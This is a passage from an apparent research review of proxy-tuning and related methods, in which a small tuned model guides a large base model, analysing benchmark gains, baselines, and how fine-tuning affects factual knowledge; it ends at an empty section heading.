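This is a single answer, but a speed test also supports the claim that few tokens change. Mitchell and colleagues had the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 Chat model draft several tokens at a time, then had the 70-billion-weight base model and the small untuned model check the whole draft at once. The program kept the draft up to the first token that the full formula would not have produced. With eight-token drafts, generation on everyday chat prompts sped up from 6.0 to 13.8 tokens per second, compared with 28 for the small tuned model alone. If the large model can check eight tokens about as fast as it can write one, each draft took roughly 0.42 seconds and yielded almost six tokens, which matches an acceptance rate of about 90% per token.

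So measured against the large base model, guidance seems to change greetings and connecting words, and measured against the small tuned model, it seems to change facts. Both can be true of the same answer because the guided logits are a sum, G = L + T − U, and each comparison subtracts a different part of it:

G − L = T − U

G − T = L − U

Liu and colleagues compared G with L, which shows the effect of tuning the small model. Mitchell and colleagues compared G with T, which shows the difference between a large and a small pretrained model. The table shows both comparisons at two positions in one answer, with invented probabilities and only two plausible tokens at each position.

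| | "Thank" as the opening word | The right city as the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Large base model | 12% | 88% |
| Small untuned model | 12% | 27% |
| Small tuned model | 88% | 27% |
| Guided model | 88% | 88% |
| Change from the large base model | +76 points | 0 |
| Change from the small tuned model | 0 | +61 points |

The city doesn't appear in the first comparison because the large base model already ranked it first and tuning didn't change how the small model scored it. "Thank" doesn't appear in the second because the small tuned model would have written it anyway. Neither comparison alone fully accounts for the answer.

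The comparisons would differ in another way if tuning had taught the small model a new fact. T − U would then be large at the position of that fact, and the change would appear in Liu and colleagues' comparison. Their comparison is therefore the right one for finding transferred knowledge, but the fact would almost certainly have been too rare to appear in the list of frequent words.

### Other tuning data and other guided models

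In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) examined T − U directly, without steering a larger model. They ran a tuned model and its untuned version over a general collection of text and, at each position, listed the tokens whose logits tuning had raised most. Then they counted how often each token appeared in these lists. The count covers the whole vocabulary, so a token can rank highly even if the model never writes it.

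Kocher and colleagues studied one model that had been trained on synthetic documents containing false claims about cake baking and about comments in Python code. They clustered the tokens this model promoted. One cluster contained "Cake", "culinary", "Bakery" and Chinese words for baking and cooking, and another contained "Script" and "Code". A third consisted almost entirely of fragments in capital letters, which they trace to the headings of the training documents. The same offset therefore reflected both the subject matter and the layout of those documents. However, tokens like "Cake" show only what the false claims were about, not whether the offset would make a larger model repeat them. A token's logit can also rise a lot while the token remains too improbable to be generated.

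The tokens that change under direct tuning also depend on the training data. *ADEPT* found that continued pretraining on medical text shifted 2.18% of positions on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, and that medical terms dominated the shifted tokens. "Here" and "Additionally" therefore probably topped Liu and colleagues' list because their small model was trained to chat, and an offset from a medical model would probably promote different words.

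Researchers have since applied the formula to models newer than Llama 2. In *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025), a pair of OLMo 2 models with 1 billion weights each steered Llama 3.1 8B, and the guided model consistently outperformed both the large base model and the small tuned one. Benchmark scores don't show which tokens were responsible for the improvement. *ProxyThinker* (Xiao, Koo and colleagues, 2025) gives one example from reasoning about images. After a mistaken argument, a small reasoning model gave high probability to "Wait", "However" and "But", while the untuned models continued as if the argument were correct.

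*Nudging* examines the tokens in more answers but steers the model differently. The large base model writes until the probability of its top token falls below a threshold (40% for Llama 2). The small tuned model then supplies one word, and the base model resumes. In most of the tests, only about 10% of the final tokens came from the small model. The paper describes these as largely formatting markers and transition words, such as "Great", "1." and "Here", and attributes most of the facts and reasoning to the base model. It supports this with examples but doesn't count the tokens by category. The method itself also makes this result likely because the small model, unlike a large offset, can never overrule a confident base model.

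*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) reports which tokens were replaced, information missing from Liu and colleagues' list of new tokens. Its researchers added only what they call superficial knowledge to a base model. In their examples, "To" replaced "##", a heading mark, and "There", the first piece of "Therefore", replaced "The". They class these changes as stylistic, but also say that "To" leads the model to recall what the question asks for.

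All of these methods assume that a small tuned model's behavior is a fair substitute for the effect of tuning the large model directly. *Nudging* tested part of this assumption. It took the shifted positions, where direct tuning had produced a token outside the base model's top three, and checked whether that token was among the small tuned model's top three.

| Model family | Arithmetic (GSM) | Exam questions (MMLU) | Open-ended requests |
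|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (7B and 70B) | 82.6% | 65.4% | 69.7% |
| Gemma 2 (2B and 27B) | 87.6% | 58.2% | 59.6% |
| OLMo (1B and 7B) | 38.0% | 42.7% | 46.9% |

For Llama 2 and Gemma 2, the small tuned model predicts the large one's shifted tokens fairly well, and does so better in arithmetic than elsewhere. This suggests that tuning changes more than a few stock phrases, since otherwise agreement might be closest on open-ended requests, where greetings and caveats are most common. The OLMo figures are much lower, although its two models are closest in size, so the match depends on more than the size gap. The test uses the small tuned model's own ranking, not its offset, so it can't show how often guidance would have put the same token first.

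## Which benchmarks improve under guidance, and which do not?

Counting the words that guidance changes doesn't show whether the answers improve, which Liu and colleagues tested on four benchmarks. They report that guidance from the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 Chat model closed an average of 88% of the gap between the plain 70-billion-weight Llama 2 and its directly tuned Chat version. The "gap closed" is the guided model's gain over the large base model, divided by the directly tuned model's gain over the same base model. The five scores behind the average range from about 53% to 121%, so 88% doesn't describe any one benchmark well.

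### The Llama 2 results, benchmark by benchmark

AlpacaFarm has 805 open-ended requests, and GPT-4 judges whether each answer beats one from text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. For GSM, the school arithmetic problems, a program compares the last number in the answer with the correct result. For ToxiGen, a classifier counts toxic responses, so lower scores are better. TruthfulQA has two versions, which are scored separately. One is multiple choice, with up to four options. In the other, two classifiers judge whether a free-text answer is both true and informative. All scores are percentages.

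| Model | AlpacaFarm wins | GSM correct | ToxiGen toxic | TruthfulQA, multiple choice | TruthfulQA, open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small tuned model, 7B | 82.5 | 23.0 | 0.0 | 55.9 | 81.3 |
| Large base model, 13B | 2.1 | 6.6 | 70.4 | 38.6 | 49.1 |
| Guided model, 13B | 83.4 | 26.4 | 0.1 | 57.4 | 82.0 |
| Directly tuned model, 13B | 87.3 | 32.4 | 0.0 | 61.6 | 80.4 |
| Large base model, 70B | 3.7 | 9.6 | 67.4 | 42.3 | 53.9 |
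| Guided model, 70B | 88.0 | 32.0 | 0.0 | 59.2 | 85.1 |
| Directly tuned model, 70B | 90.4 | 51.8 | 0.0 | 68.3 | 79.6 |

For GSM at 70 billion weights, the gap closed is (32.0 − 9.6) / (51.8 − 9.6), or 53%. The next table gives the same calculation for every benchmark. Its last column applies the formula to the small tuned model used on its own.

| Benchmark | Guided 13B | Guided 70B | Small tuned model alone, on the 70B scale |
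|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, open | 105% | 121% | 107% |
| ToxiGen | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| AlpacaFarm | 95% | 97% | 91% |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | 82% | 65% | 52% |
| GSM | 77% | 53% | 32% |
| Average | 92% | 87% | 76% |

The averages differ from the 91.1% and 88.1% that Liu and colleagues report by slightly more than rounding in the published scores can explain, but the difference is too small to affect any conclusion.

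The last column weakens the headline figure of 88% more. On these benchmarks the small chat model alone closes 76% of the gap, so adding the 70-billion-weight base model raises the average by only about 11 points. Most of the 88% therefore comes from the small chat model doing fairly well on these tests and the large base model doing very badly.

The open TruthfulQA score also raises the average. On that benchmark, the guided model beats the directly tuned one because its answers are more often true, though slightly less often informative. The average falls to 83% if that score is capped at 100%, and to 79% if the benchmark is excluded.

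On three of the benchmarks, the larger model adds less when it is guided than when it is tuned directly. On GSM, the directly tuned 70-billion-weight model beats the small tuned model by 28.8 points, while the guided model beats it by 9.0, about a third as much. The corresponding leads are 12.4 and 3.3 points on multiple-choice TruthfulQA, and 7.9 and 5.5 on AlpacaFarm. ToxiGen can't show any benefit from scale, because the small tuned model already produces no toxic responses. Some of these differences could also be chance. With 805 requests, a win rate can easily move by two or three points, so the 13-billion-weight guided model's 0.9-point lead on AlpacaFarm means very little.

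On GSM, guidance also falls further behind direct tuning as the large model grows. Going from 13 to 70 billion parameters adds 19.4 points to the directly tuned model's score but only 5.6 to the guided model's. This may be because direct tuning draws on abilities that the small pair lacks and so can't convey through the offset.

Taken at face value, these results fit the idea that guidance transfers mostly style. Guidance closes nearly the whole gap on benchmarks where tone and caution decide the score. Where the model must produce or pick one correct answer, it closes only half to two-thirds of the gap at 70 billion weights. But the large base models scored so badly that it's unclear what their scores measure.

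### Why the unguided scores are so low

Liu and colleagues tested all models zero-shot, with no worked examples in the prompt, because the Llama 2 Chat models struggled to follow the format of examples. But without examples, a pretrained model may not treat a question as something to answer. On AlpacaFarm, the base model received only the request. On ToxiGen, the prompt had "Complete the following" above a list of hateful statements, so a model that added another hateful statement was following the instruction.

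The GSM grading rule made this problem worse because it took the last number in the output as the answer. A model could write up to 512 tokens, with no marker to stop it after the answer. If it went on to invent another question, as base models often do, the program might grade a number from that question instead.

*Nudging* shows an output from the plain 70-billion-weight Llama 2 on a question asking for Jen's total spending when she spends $400 on supplies and 50% more on tickets. The model wrote the correct total of $1,000, but then subtracted the supplies again to get $600 and posed a new question about Jen. A score of 9.6% therefore reflects poor stopping and question-answering habits as well as poor arithmetic.

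The same paper also reports a better baseline, few-shot prompting, which includes examples in the prompt. It gave base models Lin and colleagues' prompt, which combines general instructions with three example exchanges, and used it unchanged on 11 benchmarks. With this prompt, Llama 2 solved 47.3% of the GSM problems, compared with 10.0% zero-shot and 48.5% for the 70-billion-weight Chat model. (The paper names only the model family for the few-shot result, but all its other Llama 2 base scores come from the 70-billion-weight model.) The prompt thus closed 97% of the gap on GSM without a small model or any tuning.

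On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, the prompt raised the base model's score from 26.6%, roughly the level of guessing, to 63.9%, which is higher than the Chat model's 57.4%. So the base model already contained the knowledge needed for these questions, but the zero-shot test had failed to elicit it.

Guidance also helps most on the benchmarks where a prompt helps most. The prompt raised Llama 2's score by more than 30 points on four of the 11 benchmarks: MMLU and three sets of arithmetic problems (GSM, SVAMP and MultiArith). Proxy-tuning also produced its largest gains on these four, from 26 to 65 points. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the base model already scored 78.3% zero-shot. The prompt added only 2.9 points, and guidance lowered the score. So a large gain from guidance often means that the zero-shot score was far below what the model could do.

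Open-ended requests may have the same problem, although guidance looks most impressive on AlpacaFarm. GPT-4o rated answers to a mixed set of such requests from 1 to 5. Llama 2 averaged 4.39 with the three-example prompt, compared with 4.24 when a small chat model inserted words wherever the base model was unsure. The equivalent scores for Gemma 2 were 4.45 and 4.41. These results show that a base model can write good chat answers with only a suitable prompt, but they don't test the offset.

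However, a single prompt does not reliably measure what a base model can do. The same prompt cut Llama 2's score on a coin-flip puzzle from 47.7% to 9.2%. It also led OLMo to treat harmless questions as unsafe, so it scored zero on that puzzle. A fair baseline would use the best of several prompts.

### The three comparisons that a guided model needs

To interpret a guided model's score, we need to compare it with three others. The prompted base model's score shows how much a few examples achieve without the small pair. The small tuned model's score shows how well it does alone. The directly tuned model's score shows how much improvement guidance fails to reproduce. If the guided model can't beat both the prompted base model and the small tuned model, anyone who only wants a good score could use the better of those two with less compute.

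*Nudging* allows all three comparisons because it tests proxy-tuning against its own method. It changes proxy-tuning slightly, considering only tokens in the top 100 of all three models. The guided scores come from 200 questions per benchmark, so they could easily be off by six or seven points. The other scores come from up to 1,000 questions.

| Large model and benchmark | Base, zero-shot | Base, three-example prompt | Small tuned model | Guided model | Directly tuned model |
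|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, GSM | 10.0 | 47.3 | 25.5 | 42.5 | 48.5 |
| Gemma 2 27B, GSM | 6.7 | 70.2 | 63.8 | 78.5 | 85.4 |
| OLMo 7B, GSM | 18.8 | 17.0 | 10.2 | 18.0 | 14.1 |
| Llama 2 70B, MMLU | 26.6 | 63.9 | 40.9 | 53.0 | 57.4 |
| Gemma 2 27B, MMLU | 17.7 | 70.4 | 57.5 | 65.0 | 75.1 |
| OLMo 7B, MMLU | 22.5 | 26.5 | 31.6 | 34.0 | 49.8 |

Guidance scores much higher than the zero-shot base model in four of the six rows, but it clearly beats both the prompted base model and the small tuned model in only one. That row is Gemma 2 on GSM, where guidance leads them by 8 and 15 points, respectively. For OLMo on MMLU, guidance is also ahead of both, but its 2.4-point lead over the small tuned model could easily be due to chance. For Llama 2, the base model with three examples did better than the guided model on both benchmarks.

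The MMLU results provide little evidence about whether an offset can transfer facts. The guided Llama 2 and Gemma 2 models beat their small tuned models by 12 and 8 points, so the large models contributed something. But the guided models scored lower than the same large models did with examples, which suggests that guidance brought out only part of what the large models had learned in pretraining.

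The paper also tests a control that drops the small untuned model and averages the next-token probabilities of the large base model and the small tuned model. If the subtraction matters, proxy-tuning should beat this averaging. Over all 11 benchmarks together, proxy-tuning beat averaging for Llama 2 (53.2% to 48.0%), lost to it for Gemma 2 (61.2% to 65.9%), and was about level with it for OLMo. Proxy-tuning scored higher on MMLU in all three families, and its Gemma 2 losses came mostly from commonsense questions and word puzzles. The comparison isn't quite even, because the averaging used only each model's top five tokens.

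### Results by type of task

The 11 benchmarks fall into four groups. The next table gives each group's average score for the small tuned model, the guided model and the directly tuned model, in that order.

| Group | Llama 2 | Gemma 2 | OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (3 benchmarks) | 43.9 / 57.0 / 58.8 | 76.1 / 85.4 / 90.5 | 18.9 / 28.9 / 23.2 |
| Exam knowledge (MMLU) | 40.9 / 53.0 / 57.4 | 57.5 / 65.0 / 75.1 | 31.6 / 34.0 / 49.8 |
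| Commonsense (5 benchmarks) | 48.5 / 58.7 / 64.1 | 57.7 / 58.9 / 75.8 | 41.3 / 44.5 / 53.4 |
| Letter and coin puzzles (2 benchmarks) | 26.2 / 33.9 / 34.8 | 19.3 / 28.7 / 46.7 | 24.6 / 28.3 / 22.5 |

Arithmetic benefits most from guidance. On arithmetic, guidance recovers almost nine-tenths of the directly tuned large model's advantage over the small tuned one for Llama 2, and about two-thirds for Gemma 2. For Gemma 2, it recovers less than half of that advantage on MMLU and hardly any on the commonsense questions.

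This reverses the earlier pattern, in which GSM had the smallest share of its gap closed. Both experiments used the same three Llama 2 models on GSM, and their scores for the base, small tuned and directly tuned models roughly agree. Yet the guided model solved 32.0% of the problems in the first experiment, closing 53% of the gap, and 42.5% in the second, closing 84%. Sampling error is unlikely to explain the whole difference. The limit to the top 100 tokens may have helped by removing extreme offsets on improbable tokens. The prompt may also matter, since an arithmetic prompt printed in *Nudging* includes an instruction to walk through the reasoning steps, while the one Liu and colleagues used includes only an instruction to answer the question. Whatever the cause, the 53% is weak support for the claim that guidance transfers style better than reasoning.

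Guidance can also lower a score, and it seems to do so mostly where direct tuning doesn't raise it. On ARC-Challenge, the 70-billion-weight Llama 2 scored 78.3% before direct tuning and 77.6% after it, but only 69.5% with guidance. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday multiple-choice questions, OLMo scored 71.0% before direct tuning, 70.9% after it and 62.5% with guidance. In both cases the small tuned model was much weaker than the large base model. Its offset probably contained errors, with no gain from tuning to make up for them.

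The gap-closed measure fails in these cases because it divides by the directly tuned model's gain, which is close to zero or negative. In an extreme case, direct tuning lowered OLMo's GSM score from 18.8% to 14.1%, so a guided model that imitated tuning perfectly would also have got worse.

### Llama 3.1 guided by a model from another family

The newer models in *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* were a 1-billion-weight OLMo 2 pair and the plain 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1. The two families have different vocabularies, so the researchers converted all three models to predict one byte at a time (in English, usually one character) and combined their scores at that level. The table gives the benchmark results in percent.

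| Benchmark | Help in the prompt | Large base model | Small tuned model | Guided model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | None | 0.9 | 33.5 | 33.5 |
| GSM | Five worked examples | 55.3 | 51.9 | 76.6 |
| MMLU | An instruction to reason step by step | 27.8 | 35.2 | 59.5 |

AlpacaEval 2 also tests open-ended requests. A language model compares each answer with a reference answer, and the score corrects for length. The guided model only tied with the small tuned model, so its advantage over that model, which the paper calls consistent, holds on two of the three tests. Using a base model eight times larger did not measurably improve the score. As with AlpacaFarm, we would expect this if chat tuning teaches a manner of answering that the small model already has.

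The GSM result is the strongest evidence so far that guidance can do more than a prompt. All the models saw five worked examples, so the base model's 55.3% is a fair baseline. Guidance added 21.3 points, and the guided model also beat the small tuned model by 24.7 points. Both differences are much larger than the sampling error of two to three points. The examples had already shown the base model how to lay out a solution and write down its steps, so output format is unlikely to explain the gain. Tuning may have taught the small model to take more careful steps, or it may have improved the model's arithmetic directly. *Nudging* notes that developers now often use tuning to strengthen mathematics and programming as well as instruction following.

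MMLU shows a similar gain, but the evidence is weaker. The prompt contained no examples, and the base model's 27.8% is close to the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions. Llama 2 and Gemma 2 both started at or below that level and rose above 60% with three examples. The lack of examples may well have held Llama 3.1 back too, in which case much of the 32-point gain would be elicitation. The comparison with the small tuned model is more informative, because that model scored only 35.2% and so could hardly have supplied most of the correct answers.

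There is no directly tuned Llama 3.1 in this comparison, so we can't calculate how much of the gap guidance closed.

### Tests in which guidance failed

The clearest failures in newer models come from word insertion, the method that *Nudging* uses instead of an offset. These results don't directly apply to the offset, but they show what can go wrong when a small tuned model guides a large base model.

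With Llama 3, the 8-billion-weight Instruct model solved 73.3% of the GSM problems alone, but when it guided the 70-billion-weight base model, the pair solved only 68.5%. On MMLU, the pair scored 66.2%, slightly above the small tuned model's 64.9% but far below the directly tuned model's 78.4%. The paper attributes the GSM result to real skill in mathematics that the small model gained from tuning. It cites MATH, a set of harder problems, on which the small model scored 51.9% without examples and the 70-billion-weight base model scored 41.4% with them. If tuning adds skill, some of that skill is lost when an untuned model does most of the writing.

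In *To Intervene or Not*, Gan, Li and Luo (2026) tested word insertion on six benchmarks, using small tuned models and larger base models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. Results depended heavily on the small model. On samples of 100 GSM problems, Llama 3.1 8B's score rose from 11% to 59% with help from a 1-billion-parameter Gemma model, but only to 27% with Qwen3 1.7B. Qwen3 1.7B also failed across all six benchmarks when it guided the larger Qwen3 base model.

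The rise from 11% to 59% also depends heavily on the baseline. The same Llama 3.1 base model scored 55.3% when prompted with five worked examples, which would reduce the gain from 48 points to about 4.

On TruthfulQA, guidance could make a base model worse. Unguided, Gemma 2 9B answered 58% of a 100-question sample correctly. Guided by each of the three small models, it scored between 40% and 47%, while direct tuning raised its score to 67%. With so few questions, the smallest drop could be chance, but all three small models lowered the score. In the Llama 2 results, by contrast, guidance improved both TruthfulQA scores. The methods and models differ, and part of the Llama 2 gain may come from the system prompt that only the chat models received. Liu and colleagues say this prompt dramatically improved those models' performance.

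Gan and colleagues also found that scores tended to be lower where the small model intervened more often, especially above about 20% of tokens. But when they stopped guidance once it reached 15% of tokens, GSM scores fell for all four pairs tested, for example from 54% to 46% when Qwen guided Gemma. They conclude that frequent intervention is a symptom of bad suggestions, not the cause of the low scores. Their safety scores are harder to use because the Llama-guided Gemma model scored 10% on a 100-prompt sample of XSTest, which checks whether models refuse harmless requests, but 90% on the full set.

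Guidance may also do badly on instructions with strict rules, which the chat benchmarks hardly measure. AlpacaFarm and AlpacaEval 2 rely on a language model's overall judgement, so a friendly, well-organized answer can score well even if it ignores part of the request. *Nudging* includes a request for a sentence of praise in which every word starts with Y. The plain 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 produced some suitable words ("young, yummy, yogic") before repeating "yawning". With guidance, it gave a polite introduction followed by "You are a helpful assistant". This is one example, not a benchmark result, but it shows how guidance can improve an answer's tone while making its content worse.

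### The evidence by category

The table below covers small models tuned as general assistants. It leaves out small models trained on code, trivia or arithmetic solutions, because their tuning data cover the subject of the test. It also leaves out small models tuned for long reasoning. Zhang and colleagues used such models to raise the scores of two 32-billion-parameter models on AIME, an American mathematics competition, by 1.7 to 2.9 points.

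| Category | Typical effect of the offset | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended requests | Closes nearly the whole gap to direct tuning, with little or no advantage over the small tuned model | Moderate. Two tests agree, but the base models had poor prompts and language models judged the answers |
| Refusing to continue toxic text | Toxicity falls to about zero, as it does for the small tuned model alone | Strong for Llama 2, but the test can't show any contribution from the large model |
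| Misleading questions, open answers | Equals or beats direct tuning | Moderate. One model family, with a system prompt that only the chat model received |
| Misleading questions, multiple choice | Closes 65–82% of the gap | Weak. One model family, and the lead over the small tuned model is within sampling error |
| Arithmetic word problems | Large gains. Beats a prompted base model for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, but not for Llama 2 | Strongest overall. Four sets of models, though the size of the gain depends heavily on the set-up |
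| Exam knowledge (MMLU) | Usually beats the small tuned model. Falls short of direct tuning, and of a prompted base model for Llama 2 and Gemma 2 | Moderate. Four sets of models, but no few-shot baseline for Llama 3.1 |
| Commonsense questions | Small average gains over the small tuned model, and losses where the base model was already strong | Weak. One paper, with 200 questions per benchmark |
| Letter and coin puzzles | Erratic, from no change to a gain of about 20 points over the small tuned model | Weak. One paper, and scores that depend on details such as upper-case letters |

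## Where do the facts in a guided answer come from?

On exam questions, guided models usually score higher than the small tuned models that guide them, which suggests that the large base model supplies some of the correct answers. But the scores also depend on how well each model handles the prompt and the answer format. To isolate the source of the facts, Mitchell and colleagues varied the scale of pretraining and the scale of tuning separately.

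### Combining pretraining and tuning from different model sizes

In the formula L + (T − U), the pretrained model L can be larger or smaller than T and U. These two cases and the two ordinary tuned models make four combinations, shown here for Llama 2.

| Pretraining | Tuning | Models used |
|---|---|---|
| Small | Small | 7B Chat |
| Large | Small | 70B base + (7B Chat − 7B base) |
| Small | Large | 7B base + (70B Chat − 70B base) |
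| Large | Large | 70B Chat |

The second row is the usual guided model. The third has no practical use, since anyone who can run the 70B Chat model would use it directly, but it tests what large-scale tuning adds once the large model's pretraining is subtracted.

Mitchell and colleagues did the same with Llama 1 and with the 7- and 180-billion-weight models of Falcon, another open family. Each combination answered 256 prompts from Anthropic-HH, a set of mostly everyday requests to a chatbot, and 256 from ELI5, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations of science, history and other subjects. GPT-4 counted the factual errors in each answer. It also rated helpfulness by estimating the probability that an extremely critical user would be completely satisfied.

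They then rescaled the scores so that the small tuned model got 0 and the large tuned model got 1. This scale is stricter than the gap-closed measure, which sets 0 at the large base model's score.

Averaged over the three families and both sets of prompts, large pretraining with small tuning achieved nearly 70% of the factuality gain. It also improved helpfulness, but by less. Small pretraining with large tuning mostly improved helpfulness.

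The guided model and the small tuned model share the same chat tuning, so the gain in factuality must come from L − U, the difference between the two pretrained models.

Mitchell and colleagues' question about Yo-Yo Ma's birthplace shows why the two mixed combinations behave so differently. The table uses invented probabilities for three possible answers.

| Model | Year of birth | Right city | Wrong city |
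|---|---|---|---|
| Small untuned | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| Small tuned | 20% | 40% | 40% |
| Large base | 60% | 36% | 4% |
| Large tuned | 10% | 81% | 9% |
| Large pretraining, small tuning | 20% | 72% | 8% |
| Small pretraining, large tuning | 10% | 45% | 45% |

Tuning makes both models more likely to name a city, especially the large one. It doesn't change the odds between the two cities, which are 9 to 1 in favor of the right one in the large base model and even in the small one. Combining the large model's pretraining with the small model's tuning therefore gives the right city a probability of 72%, compared with 40% in the small tuned model. The reverse combination names a city 90% of the time, but only half of those answers are right.

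### How reliable are the factuality scores?

Mitchell and colleagues checked GPT-4's fact-checking on 100 ELI5 answers written by a 40-billion-parameter Falcon model. They chose this model because GPT-4 found errors in about half of its answers. GPT-4 and crowdworkers agreed 61% of the time on whether an answer contained any error. This is low, since random labels would have agreed with GPT-4 about 50% of the time.

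They then labeled 30 of the disputed answers themselves and sided with GPT-4 in 77% of them, with a standard error of 7.8 points. If GPT-4 and the crowdworkers made their mistakes independently, the two figures together would imply that GPT-4 was right about 86% of the time and the crowdworkers about 65%. The 86% is probably optimistic, because both may have accepted the same popular misconceptions.

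Counting errors also favors answers that make fewer claims, including refusals to answer. This probably doesn't explain much of the result here. The guided model shares its tuning with the small tuned model, so there is little reason to expect its answers to be more evasive, and its helpfulness score also rose.

The 70% figure is still rough. In a separate test, the guided Llama 2 model averaged 0.300 errors per prompt. If that test also used 256 prompts, chance could easily move the average by about 0.07 either way. Mitchell and colleagues also tried switching off the contrast between the pretrained models for tokens to which the small tuned model gave low probability. Three versions of this filter gave 0.289, 0.352 and 0.348 errors per prompt, and these differences could all be due to chance. The rescaled scores are even noisier because they divide one difference by another.

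The Llama 1 comparison was also uneven. Its tuned models came from Vicuna, a version of Llama 1 trained on conversations that users had shared, and the largest had 33 billion weights. The guided model used the 65-billion-weight Llama 1 base model, which gave it an advantage in pretraining over the Vicuna model meant to mark the top of the scale, so the direction of the result is more trustworthy than its exact size.

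### Why was the guided model more truthful than the directly tuned one?

Guidance beat direct tuning on open-ended TruthfulQA questions. Liu and colleagues report truthfulness and informativeness separately. At 70 billion weights, the guided model's answers were truthful 92.3% of the time and informative 92.8% of the time, compared with 85.8% and 93.8% for the directly tuned model. Combining these figures with the share of answers that were both truthful and informative gives three groups, in percent.

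| Model | True and informative | True but uninformative | False |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large base, 13B | 49.1 | 7.8 | 43.1 |
| Guided, 13B | 82.0 | 8.5 | 9.5 |
| Directly tuned, 13B | 80.4 | 6.9 | 12.7 |
| Large base, 70B | 53.9 | 6.1 | 40.0 |
| Guided, 70B | 85.1 | 7.2 | 7.7 |
| Directly tuned, 70B | 79.6 | 6.2 | 14.2 |

At 70B, the guided model's rate of false answers was 6.5 points lower than the directly tuned model's. With 817 questions, that difference is too large to be due to chance, though the 3.2-point difference at 13B is borderline.

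Liu and colleagues suggest that guidance may preserve knowledge better than direct tuning does. Direct tuning changes the large model's weights and can overwrite what it learned in pretraining, while guidance leaves the weights unchanged. Another possibility is that the guided model is more inclined to hedge or to reject a question's premise, which would help on TruthfulQA's misleading questions.

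Declining to answer can explain only a little of the difference. The guided 70B model's share of true but uninformative answers was 1.0 point higher, while its share of answers that were both true and informative was 5.5 points higher. If a change in manner explains the result, that change must be mainly more debunking of false claims. An answer that begins "There is no scientific evidence" can be both true and informative, and several of the words that guidance promoted most on this benchmark belong to such phrases.

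Liu and colleagues also varied the strength of the offset, α, from 0.2 to 2.0. Truthfulness rose consistently as α increased, while informativeness peaked at 0.4. They suggest that a little tuning helps the model address the question, but too much makes it decline to answer more often. Users can therefore trade one quality for the other by adjusting α.

Preserved knowledge alone doesn't explain why truthfulness kept rising with α. The large base model's logits are the same at every α, so raising α only gives more weight to the offset, which carries the small model's preference for rejecting myths. If the large base model's logit for a myth is 1.0 higher than for the truth, and the offset favors the truth by 0.8, the myth still leads by 0.2 at α = 1, but the truth leads by 0.6 at α = 2.

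In the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, the model has to pick one of the options, so adding caveats doesn't help. The directly tuned model beat the guided one at both sizes. If direct tuning had erased facts that guidance preserved, we would expect the guided model to do better here too. A stronger habit of debunking is therefore a more plausible explanation for the guided model's advantage on the open-ended version of this benchmark.

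### Does direct tuning damage what a model knows?

Even so, direct tuning could be damaging knowledge that TruthfulQA doesn't measure well. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge* with closed-book questions, which a model must answer from memory. They tuned five Llama 2 and Llama 3 models on questions about places, then tested them on new questions about the same topics and others.

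Before tuning, each pretrained model completed every fact many times in different wordings, and the facts were sorted by how often the model got them right. Performance peaked at only 240 training examples, whichever group the facts came from. Models tuned on 1,920 examples did up to 14 points worse, but that figure appears to compare 1,920 facts the model never got right with 240 that it got right 25–50% of the time. When both training sets contained facts the model never got right, Llama 3 8B did about 9 points worse with the larger set.

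Ye and colleagues then reset some of the tuned model's weights to their pretrained values, starting with those that had changed most. The table gives Llama 3 8B's percentage accuracy on new questions about the training topics. These scores come from this experiment and differ slightly from the main results.

| How often the pretrained model got the training facts right | 240 examples | 1,920 examples | 1,920 examples, with 20% of weights restored |
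|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 55.3 | 45.0 | 54.8 |
| Up to 25% | 58.0 | 52.4 | 58.3 |
| 25–50% | 59.3 | 58.8 | 62.2 |
| 50–75% | 59.1 | 57.7 | 58.9 |
| Over 75% | 54.0 | 55.2 | 58.7 |

Training on unfamiliar facts causes most of the damage, which extends to facts that the pretrained model knew well. After training on 1,920 unfamiliar examples, Llama 3 8B correctly answered 83.5% of questions about well-known facts, compared with 93.2% after training on other well-known facts. The unfamiliar examples hardly helped with other unfamiliar facts, where accuracy was below 2% after either kind of training.

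The restored 20% of weights accounted for about 92% of the total change from tuning. Ye and colleagues base their statement that up to 90% of the updates add no knowledge on this result. But restoring 60% of the weights, which left just over 1% of the total change, reduced accuracy to below 2%, perhaps because the model no longer gave short, direct answers.

These training sets contained only short factual questions, unlike those for a chat model. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) tuned a 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model on 15,000 ordinary instruction examples, which is closer to chat tuning, and found factual forgetting there too. Freezing some of the weights or limiting how far the model's outputs could drift reduced the forgetting, and the model still learned to follow instructions. The size of the effect depends on the training data, though. In *Fine-Tuning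 Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026), a 4-billion-weight Qwen model's accuracy on multiple-choice TruthfulQA fell by 13.9 points when it learned new knowledge.

A model that stops giving a correct answer hasn't necessarily lost the fact. *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction* (2024) suggests that training on poorly stored facts reinforces shortcuts that override what the model has memorized. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) cites Calderon and colleagues (2026), who found that models fail on factual questions mainly because they can't recall the answer, rather than because they never stored it.

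Some kinds of tuning improve recall. In *Beyond Math and Code* (2026), 100 steps of training with a reward for factual accuracy raised all six models' scores on all five sets of closed-book questions. A 13-billion-weight OLMo 2 model went from 68.6% to 81.3% on TriviaQA, a large collection of trivia questions. The test required an answer to every question, so the model couldn't raise its score by declining to answer. Such brief training probably made existing knowledge easier to recall rather than teaching the model thousands of new answers.

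Tuning can also spoil an answer by teaching a model a bad habit. In *Nudging*, the directly tuned versions of Llama 2 and Gemma 2 tended to say that a coin had a 50% chance of being tails up, although the puzzle specified who had flipped it and who had not. Direct tuning lowered the 70-billion-weight Llama 2's score on this puzzle from 47.7% to 38.3%, whereas inserting words from a small chat model raised it to 57.4%.

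### Does guidance avoid the damage?

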